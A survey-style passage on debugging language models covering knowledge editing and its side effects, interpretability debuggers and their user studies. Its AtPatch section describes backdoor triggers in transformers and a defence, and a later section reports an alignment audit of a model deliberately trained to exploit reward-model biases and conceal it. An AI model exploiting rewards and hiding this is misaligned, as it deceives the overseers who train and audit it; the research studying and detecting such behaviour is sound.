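If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at those layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already answered correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how much an edit to that layer raised the new answer's probability. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

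ROME's scores left little variation for tracing to explain, since they averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all combinations, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so a strong edit to one layer may override what the others add. This is close to a conjecture in the ROME paper that any middle MLP could store any fact. The other is that tracing finds where the forward pass carries a fact, which need not be where an edit would work best.

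So a successful edit is poor evidence of location. A programmer could make `sample 11 14` print the right numbers by overwriting the array just before the print statement, even though the bug is elsewhere. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports a similar result for truthfulness in a language model. Of 24 attention heads picked at random, five gave near-optimal control of the behaviour when edited alone, but a probe couldn't read truthfulness well from any of them.

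Later work suggests that the best layer to edit depends more on the model than on the fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tried editing each fact at every layer of three models. They found that using one fixed layer per model usually worked almost as well as using the best layer for each fact. On one dataset, Llama 2 scored 96.7% with the fixed layer and 96.9% with the best layer per fact. The gaps were largest on a set of biographies, where GPT-2 XL scored 82.6% with the fixed layer and 89.0% with the best layer per fact. Tracing picked a layer that scored only 68.9% there. Tracing still beat a random choice of layer, and a gradient-based method that Datta and colleagues propose improved on tracing's overall score by only about 2% on average in GPT-2 XL.

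Tracing also works better on some models than on others. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in blanked-out words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing matched the best layers to edit almost perfectly in one (a correlation of 0.98) but much less well in the other (0.33). Some knowledge has no single location. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a fact about the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a rule's formula and description peak in earlier layers than its worked examples do.

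### Side effects and durability

While a programmer who changes one function can list the code that calls it, an edit to a weight matrix could change any answer, because every prompt passes through that matrix. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why even a small edit can do a lot of damage. Some directions in activation space normally carry very weak signals. If a direction usually varies by 0.01 and an edit adds 0.05, the edit is tiny overall but five times as large as the signal later layers usually receive along that direction.

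The damage grows with the number of edits. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that two existing editors reduced a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to near-zero accuracy on three language tasks after 100 successive edits. Earlier edits can also fade as later ones accumulate, according to *KLOD* (2026).

Newer editors last longer, but studies disagree on how much longer. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that should leave stored facts alone. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found it relatively stable while ROME degraded severely. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), Llama 3 8B held its score on a safety benchmark until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply, with larger losses on reading comprehension. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) found that thousands of simultaneous AlphaEdit edits badly damaged mathematics and other skills, while its own method preserved nearly all of them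 after 10,000. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports that with its own method, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose only from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000. Developers tend to report that their own editor is the stable one, so the independent reproduction deserves more weight. All these figures concern further edits, but later training changes the same weights and could also undo a repair.

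Leaving the weights alone is safer than editing them. *MedKIT* (2026) compared ways of adding medical knowledge to models. The weight-editing methods AlphaEdit and MEMIT (a successor to ROME that makes many edits at once) disturbed neighbouring facts and weakened general abilities. Methods that looked up the fact and put it in the prompt had almost no such effects.

### Patching the forward pass

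Hot patching repairs a program without restarting it. For `sample`, a hot patch might correct `size` in memory at every call. AtPatch, which Weng and colleagues built for transformers, patches attention in a similar way. Their preliminary test on attacked images showed that the backdoor depends on attention to its trigger. The trigger's columns in the attention table, which hold the weights from all positions to the trigger, averaged 0.71.

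AtPatch trains a separate detector to recognise such columns. During each forward pass, the detector gives every column a probability of being abnormal. If any exceeds 0.1, AtPatch replaces that column with its average over clean inputs and rescales the others so that each row still sums to 1:

| | Trigger | Second patch | Third patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Trigger replaced | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
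| Others rescaled | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Without rescaling, the trigger in this example would still have a quarter of the remaining attention. In one test, 22.4% of attacks succeeded without this step, compared with 0.6% with the full method.

The main experiments covered six datasets, each with a different transformer architecture. Three were image datasets with planted backdoors. The other three were tables of personal data. For these, the researchers measured unfairness as the share of predictions that changed when they altered only a protected attribute such as race or age.

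| Average result | Before | With AtPatch |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor attacks that succeed | 98.83% | 0.46% |
| Accuracy of the image models | 88.92% | 88.85% |
| Predictions that change with the attribute | 9.93% | 0.04% |
| Accuracy of the tabular models | 79.20% | 79.17% |

An older method, which prunes suspicious neurons and retrains the model, still let 8.28% of attacks succeed and lowered the image models' accuracy to 75.41%. AtPatch causes less harm mainly because it leaves most clean inputs untouched. On six of the harder combinations, its detector wrongly flagged 2% to 10% of clean attention tables. A pass takes 0.5 milliseconds without AtPatch. AtPatch adds 0.1 milliseconds when it finds nothing and 0.8 milliseconds when it intervenes.

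The detector learns from a labelled debugging set. For backdoors, the set pairs clean images with copies that contain the trigger. Defenders rarely know the trigger, so the researchers search for the smallest pattern that pushes images into one class. For unfairness, they change a protected attribute and label its column abnormal if the prediction changes. A detector trained on handwritten digits also worked on pictures of clothing, but a new kind of trigger requires a new debugging set and more training. The backdoor remains in the weights, so it works again if someone switches AtPatch off.

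### Faults that do have a location

Mistakes in the code that builds or trains a transformer are much more like ordinary bugs. Jahan and colleagues built DEFault++ to diagnose them from measurements taken during training. To get examples with known faults, they deliberately introduced 52 kinds of fault into seven small models, for example by setting one attention matrix to zero or shifting the position numbers. They trained each faulty model and a clean counterpart from the same five random seeds. They kept a fault only if the faulty model performed worse in all five comparisons, because a statistical test on five pairs can't otherwise reach the usual 5% significance level. Together with an equal number of correct runs, the faulty runs made a collection of 5,556 examples.

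DEFault++ first decides whether a run is faulty, then names the part of the transformer, then the root cause. The table gives its F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses into a number between 0 and 1:

| Task | Models that classify text | Models that generate text |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a fault | 0.826 | 0.909 |
| Name the affected part | 0.850 | 0.868 |
| Name the root cause | 0.851 | 0.867 |

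The best earlier tool scored 0.566 and 0.702 at detection. Real faults were harder to diagnose. Of 11 that the researchers reproduced from public bug reports, DEFault++ detected eight and placed all eight in the right part, but found the root cause of only four. One of the four was the Diffusers fault, in which training adjusted matrices that the forward pass no longer used. The developers fixed it by making training adjust the matrix that the model runs.

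Even a partly wrong diagnosis can help with a repair of this kind. In a study with 21 participants, the share who chose the correct repair rose from 57.1% to 83.3% when they saw the tool's output, although the tool named the wrong root cause in three of the four scenarios. Knowing which part was faulty was often enough to choose the right repair, much as it is in an ordinary program.

### Deciding what counts as the bug

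Jahan and colleagues could label every fault because they could compare the model with a clean version of it. Learned behaviour usually has no clean version, so Zeller's remark that a program without a specification has only surprises applies to both diagnosis and repair.

In the earlier example of a model that repeats a user's false date, the wrong year outscored the correct one by 1.3 points. Halving the contribution of the head that copies the user's year, from 3.0 to 1.5, would put the correct year ahead by 0.2. Increasing the contribution of the MLP that recalls the correct year by half, from 2.8 to 4.2, would put it ahead by 0.1. Either edit repairs the answer to this prompt if nothing else changes. But the first might stop the model from accepting a valid correction, and the second might make it keep asserting a fact that has since changed. To say which component contains the bug,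 someone must first decide how far the model should rely on what users tell it, and the weights don't record that decision.

With AtPatch, people decide what counts as a fault when they build the debugging set. Few would dispute that a backdoor is a fault. But one of the fairness tests treats education as a protected attribute in a bank's customer data, and a bank might consider education legitimate to use. Whether the same attention column is abnormal would then depend on the policy.

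### Regression tests for a network

After a repair, programmers rerun their old tests to check that nothing else broke, which they call regression testing. Researchers who edit models have built up a similar set of checks. *KLOD* lists most of those below, shown here for the edit to Pierre Curie:

| Check | What to test after the edit |
|---|---|
| Reliability | The edited prompt gives "medicine" |
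| Generalisation | Rephrased prompts about Curie's field also give "medicine" |
| Portability | Answers that depend on Curie's field change to match |
| Locality | Other physicists keep their fields |
| Retention | Earlier edits still hold |
| Capability | Scores for reasoning, mathematics and reading stay the same |

An edit can succeed on the edited prompts and still do poorly on other tests. On one dataset, edits to the layers Datta and colleagues chose scored 95% to 99% on the edited prompts in three models, but only 48% to 59% on portability.

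The choice of test prompts matters as much as their number. Meng and colleagues also edited GPT-2 XL by ordinary fine-tuning, training it further on the new fact. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but on subjects similar to the edited one, the share of cases in which the model preferred the true answer fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. They also asked 15 volunteers to compare text from models edited with ROME and with a restricted form of fine-tuning. The volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact but less fluent, a loss that did not show up in the automatic fluency score.

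## Whether debugger-style tools help the people and agents who use them

A tool can point to the right line of code without helping the programmer, who may not look there or may not see what is wrong with it. Experiments with users can show whether a tool helps, but they are rare. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso counted fewer than 100 participants in all the studies of how developers used such tools that had been done since Weiser introduced slicing.

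### Asking why the output is wrong

The Whyline is a debugger that starts from the output instead of the code. The programmer records a run in which the fault occurs and clicks on whatever looks wrong. In a painting program that drew lines in the wrong colour, for example, the programmer can click on a line and select a question about why it has that colour. The answer is a chain of events leading back to the code that created the colour, which used the green slider's value for blue. Programmers looking for this bug without the Whyline took a median of 10 minutes and mostly searched the code for the word "color". The Whyline can also answer "why didn't" questions by showing the code that never ran and the condition that prevented it.

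*Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2009) tested the Whyline on 20 master's students in software engineering. Ten used the Whyline, and the other ten used breakpoints, stepping and print statements in an otherwise identical interface. All 20 had 30 minutes for each of two real bug reports from ArgoUML, a design program with 150,000 lines of code.

| Task | Solved with the Whyline | Solved with breakpoints |
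|---|---|---|
| Remove a checkbox that does nothing | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Explain why a menu omits a class name | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The Whyline group also finished the first task about twice as fast. The second result is less certain than the reported significance suggests, because an exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives a p-value of about 0.09. Ko and Myers reported in 2004 that an earlier version had cut debugging time by nearly a factor of eight, but that version worked only with Alice, a programming environment whose language *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program* (2010) describes as extremely simple.

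Participants in the breakpoint group often read the method that contained the bug, decided it was unimportant and never returned to it. Whyline users recognised a buggy method more quickly, but on the second task they still took a long time to understand what was wrong with it. Ko and Myers think this is because the tool has no information about what the program is supposed to do. Participants hardly ever asked "why didn't" questions, perhaps because the answers could take up to a minute or because these tasks didn't need them.

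"Why didn't" questions are easier to ask about a language model, because a researcher can compare the missing word's score with the chosen word's score, as in activation patching.

### Ranked lists of suspicious lines

Parnin and Orso tested a different kind of help, a list of lines ranked by how likely they are to contain the fault. They used a method called Tarantula, which compares the lines that run in failing and passing tests:

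```
suspicion = f / (f + p)
f = share of failing tests that run the line
p = share of passing tests that run the line
```

For example, if two tests fail and eight pass, a line that runs in both failing tests and two of the passing ones scores 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

In the main experiment, 24 graduate students each had 30 minutes to find a fault in a Tetris game and another 30 to find one in NanoXML, a library that reads XML files. Half had the list for Tetris and the other half for NanoXML. The average time for Tetris was 12 minutes 42 seconds with the list and 14:14 without it. For NanoXML, the harder task, it was 20:16 with the list and 22:30 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten students who solved both tasks, the list significantly reduced the time for Tetris, from 14:28 to 8:51. But Parnin and Orso chose this group after seeing the results, so the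 finding needs confirmation.

They then gave the list to ten more students and changed the faulty line's rank for some of them. Moving it from 7th to 35th place in Tetris, or from 83rd to 16th in NanoXML, had no significant effect, though ten people are too few to rule out a moderate one. Participants skipped around in the list, looking for lines that fitted their own guesses, which helps explain the result. Four of those given the lower rank in Tetris reached the fault through the third-ranked line, which was in the same function.

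Finding the faulty line was often not enough either. Of ten participants who clicked on it, one stopped using the tool at that point, and the others continued for another ten minutes on average. They wanted to see the values of variables, the tests that had made a line suspicious, and how the lines were connected.

Researchers usually evaluate such lists by the percentage of the program a user would have to read. The fault in NanoXML ranked 83rd, so reaching it meant reading less than 2% of the code, but several participants gave up on the list because it contained too many false leads. Searching the list for "colon" or "prefix" would have put the fault among the first five results. Parnin and Orso therefore recommend judging a list by the fault's actual rank and combining ranking with search.

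A table of the attention heads with the largest patching effects is the same kind of list. Interpretability researchers often judge such tables by how well they match measured effects, but a close match doesn't show whether a reader could use the table to explain a wrong answer.

### A session in LM-Debugger

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *LM-Debugger*, built one of the first interactive debuggers for language models. It treats an MLP's output as a sum of updates, one for each neuron:

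```
MLP output = m_1 · v_1 + m_2 · v_2 + …
```

The vector *v*<sub>i</sub> is fixed by training, while the coefficient *m*<sub>i</sub> is the neuron's activation on the current input. LM-Debugger applies the logit lens to each vector to list the words it promotes. In one session, the user wants a GPT-2 model with 24 layers to complete "My wife is working as a" with a job in software:

1. The user enters the prompt and requests a trace. For every layer, the tool shows the leading words before and after the MLP and the ten updates with the largest coefficients. At the end, the leading words are "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress".
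2. The user searches all the vectors for "software", "developer" and "engineer". Two of the results clearly promote such words, one at layer 10 and one at layer 17.
3. The user switches both on, which raises their coefficients to the largest value in their layers. Switching an update off would set its coefficient to zero.
4. The user runs the prompt again. The leading words are now "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer".

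The search by concept is close to what Parnin and Orso recommended. But the user in this session changes the answer without explaining it, having picked the two vectors for the words they promote, not for any part they played in producing "nurse". Diagnosing the answer would require switching off the updates that promote "nurse" and checking whether its score falls. The trace also leaves out attention, so it can't show which head brought information from "wife" to the last word.

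*KnowledgeDebugger*, released in July 2026, keeps these operations and adds seven methods for editing a model's weights. In one session with GPT-2 XL, the user asks for Elon Musk's birthplace and then uses ROME to change the answer from South Africa to Germany. Before the edit, "South" becomes the leading word at layer 42, while after the edit "Germany" leads from layer 24 onwards. The edit produces the answer the user wanted, but the trace suggests that the model no longer reaches its answer in the usual way.

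In another session, a single edit that moves China to Antarctica raises the model's perplexity 50-fold. The interface displays the size of the weight change beside the perplexity, and both are far outside their normal range. These are good uses for an interactive tool, because a user who checked only the edited answer would miss both problems. But a trace of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, lists 480 updates, many more than the NanoXML users were willing to read.

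### What other tools offer

Comgra, an open-source library from 2024, records activations and gradients while a PyTorch network trains, and displays them by training step and example. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, released the same year for small language models, is designed to help answer questions such as why the model chose one word over another. It shows the neurons, attention heads and sparse autoencoder features that contributed, and lets the user ablate them.

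The interpretability company Goodfire launched Silico, a commercial product, in April 2026. Goodfire claims in *Build AI models the way you write software* that Silico can break a model into interpretable features, detect problems such as undertraining, and diagnose failures before they affect customers. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists probes, sparse autoencoders, causal analysis and data attribution, which links a model's behaviour to its training examples. An AI agent plans and runs the experiments. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, the product began as an internal tool and costs business customers $1,000 per user per month.

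| Tool | What the user can inspect | What the user can change | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Debugger | Leading words and largest MLP updates at each layer | Individual updates | Developers' demonstrations |
| KnowledgeDebugger | The same, plus causal traces and signs of damage from edits | Individual updates and weights | Developers' case studies |
| Comgra | Activations and gradients during training | Nothing, since it works from a recording | Developers' examples |
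| Transformer Debugger | Contributions to one word's lead over another | Neurons, heads and features | Developers' examples |
| Silico | Features, causes and training data (company claim) | Model behaviour and training (company claim) | Company claims |

None of the five tools appears to have been tested in a controlled user study. Their demonstrations show that the operations work on selected prompts, but not whether the tools help someone find the cause of an unfamiliar fault sooner than a notebook and a library such as nnsight would.

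### Debugging an agent's steps

One debugger for AI systems has been tested this way, though it doesn't inspect the network's internals. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) is a debugger for software agents, in which an ordinary program repeatedly prompts a language model and runs the tool the model chooses. It can pause before and after each model call and tool call, and it lets the developer edit the prompt, the reply, the tool call or its result. It also records every change to the code the agent is working on. Connecting it to three existing agents required changing about 40 lines of code in each.

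Hutter and Pradel gave six participants AgentStepper and another six raw agent logs. All 12 were computer science students or doctoral candidates. They first answered 14 questions about an agent that had got stuck repeating the same edit, then looked for bugs in two other agents. One participant in the AgentStepper group already knew those two agents, so the researchers excluded that person's bug-finding results.

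| Result | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on the questions | 64% | 67% |
| First bug found | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Second bug found | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Average frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The tool made almost no difference to how well people understood the agent's behaviour. The difference in bugs found is large, and Hutter and Pradel call it statistically significant, but an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.24 for each bug. Combining the two tasks still gives 0.07, and that counts each participant twice. The drop in frustration is encouraging but doesn't show that people reached better answers.

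The participants also worked from recorded runs, so the study tested AgentStepper's display more than its breakpoints or live editing. The display showed information that was hard to find in the logs. In one case, a tool reported success although the agent's change had never reached the code, and the list of code changes made this easy to see.

### An audit carried out by an agent

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested interpretability tools with an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the user. The agent had to investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to misbehave. The training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of them and to hide this.

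In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an agent succeeded only if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Finding a single bias, such as adding chocolate to recipes, was not enough. Among agents without access to the training data, those that could read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those that couldn't, even if they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

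A successful agent typically worked much like a Whyline user. It got the model to produce something odd, then read descriptions of the activations behind that reply. The NLA helped agents connect a behaviour to its cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

The improvement is substantial, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. Some conditions also favoured the NLA. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they judged the old rules too strict on reports that used it.

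Access to training data changed the result. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. The NLA gave them no advantage, and the researchers describe it as almost a distraction. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse because they wrongly assumed the fault came from that data and mostly looked there. The people who used Tarantula's list also followed their own guesses about where to look.

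### When the user can run thousands of experiments

An AI agent can work through a list of 480 updates without getting bored. It can switch off each one, repeat the test on other prompts and save every result. This removes one reason ranked lists failed to help people, but it creates a statistical problem.

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 components, of which ten really affect a behaviour. Each test detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time:

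| Stage | Real effects found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| First test of all 1,000 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 990 × 0.05 ≈ 50 |
| Second test of the positives, on new prompts | 8 × 0.8 ≈ 6 | 50 × 0.05 ≈ 2 or 3 |

After the first stage, about six in seven of the agent's discoveries are false, and an agent that reports only its most striking results could make a convincing case from these. The second test removes most of the false discoveries if they arose by chance. But if ablation misleads because later components compensate, or a patch works through a pathway the model does not normally use, the same error can recur on every new prompt, and the agent needs a different kind of experiment. Readers of the agent's report also need to know how many tests it ran.

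Some experiments also take too much compute to run in bulk. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. At 300 tokens each, describing one layer's activations for a 10,000-token transcript would take three million tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for long transcripts, so an agent still has to choose which activations to read.

Goodfire's Nick Cammarata expects agents to make a much bigger difference. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons are understandable without a sparse autoencoder, even in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. If so, agents could study a network's neurons directly and test very large numbers of explanations for them. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and Goodfire sells an agent for such work. An independent test could give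 agents models in which other researchers had planted faults, then count the causes the agents find and the false ones they report.
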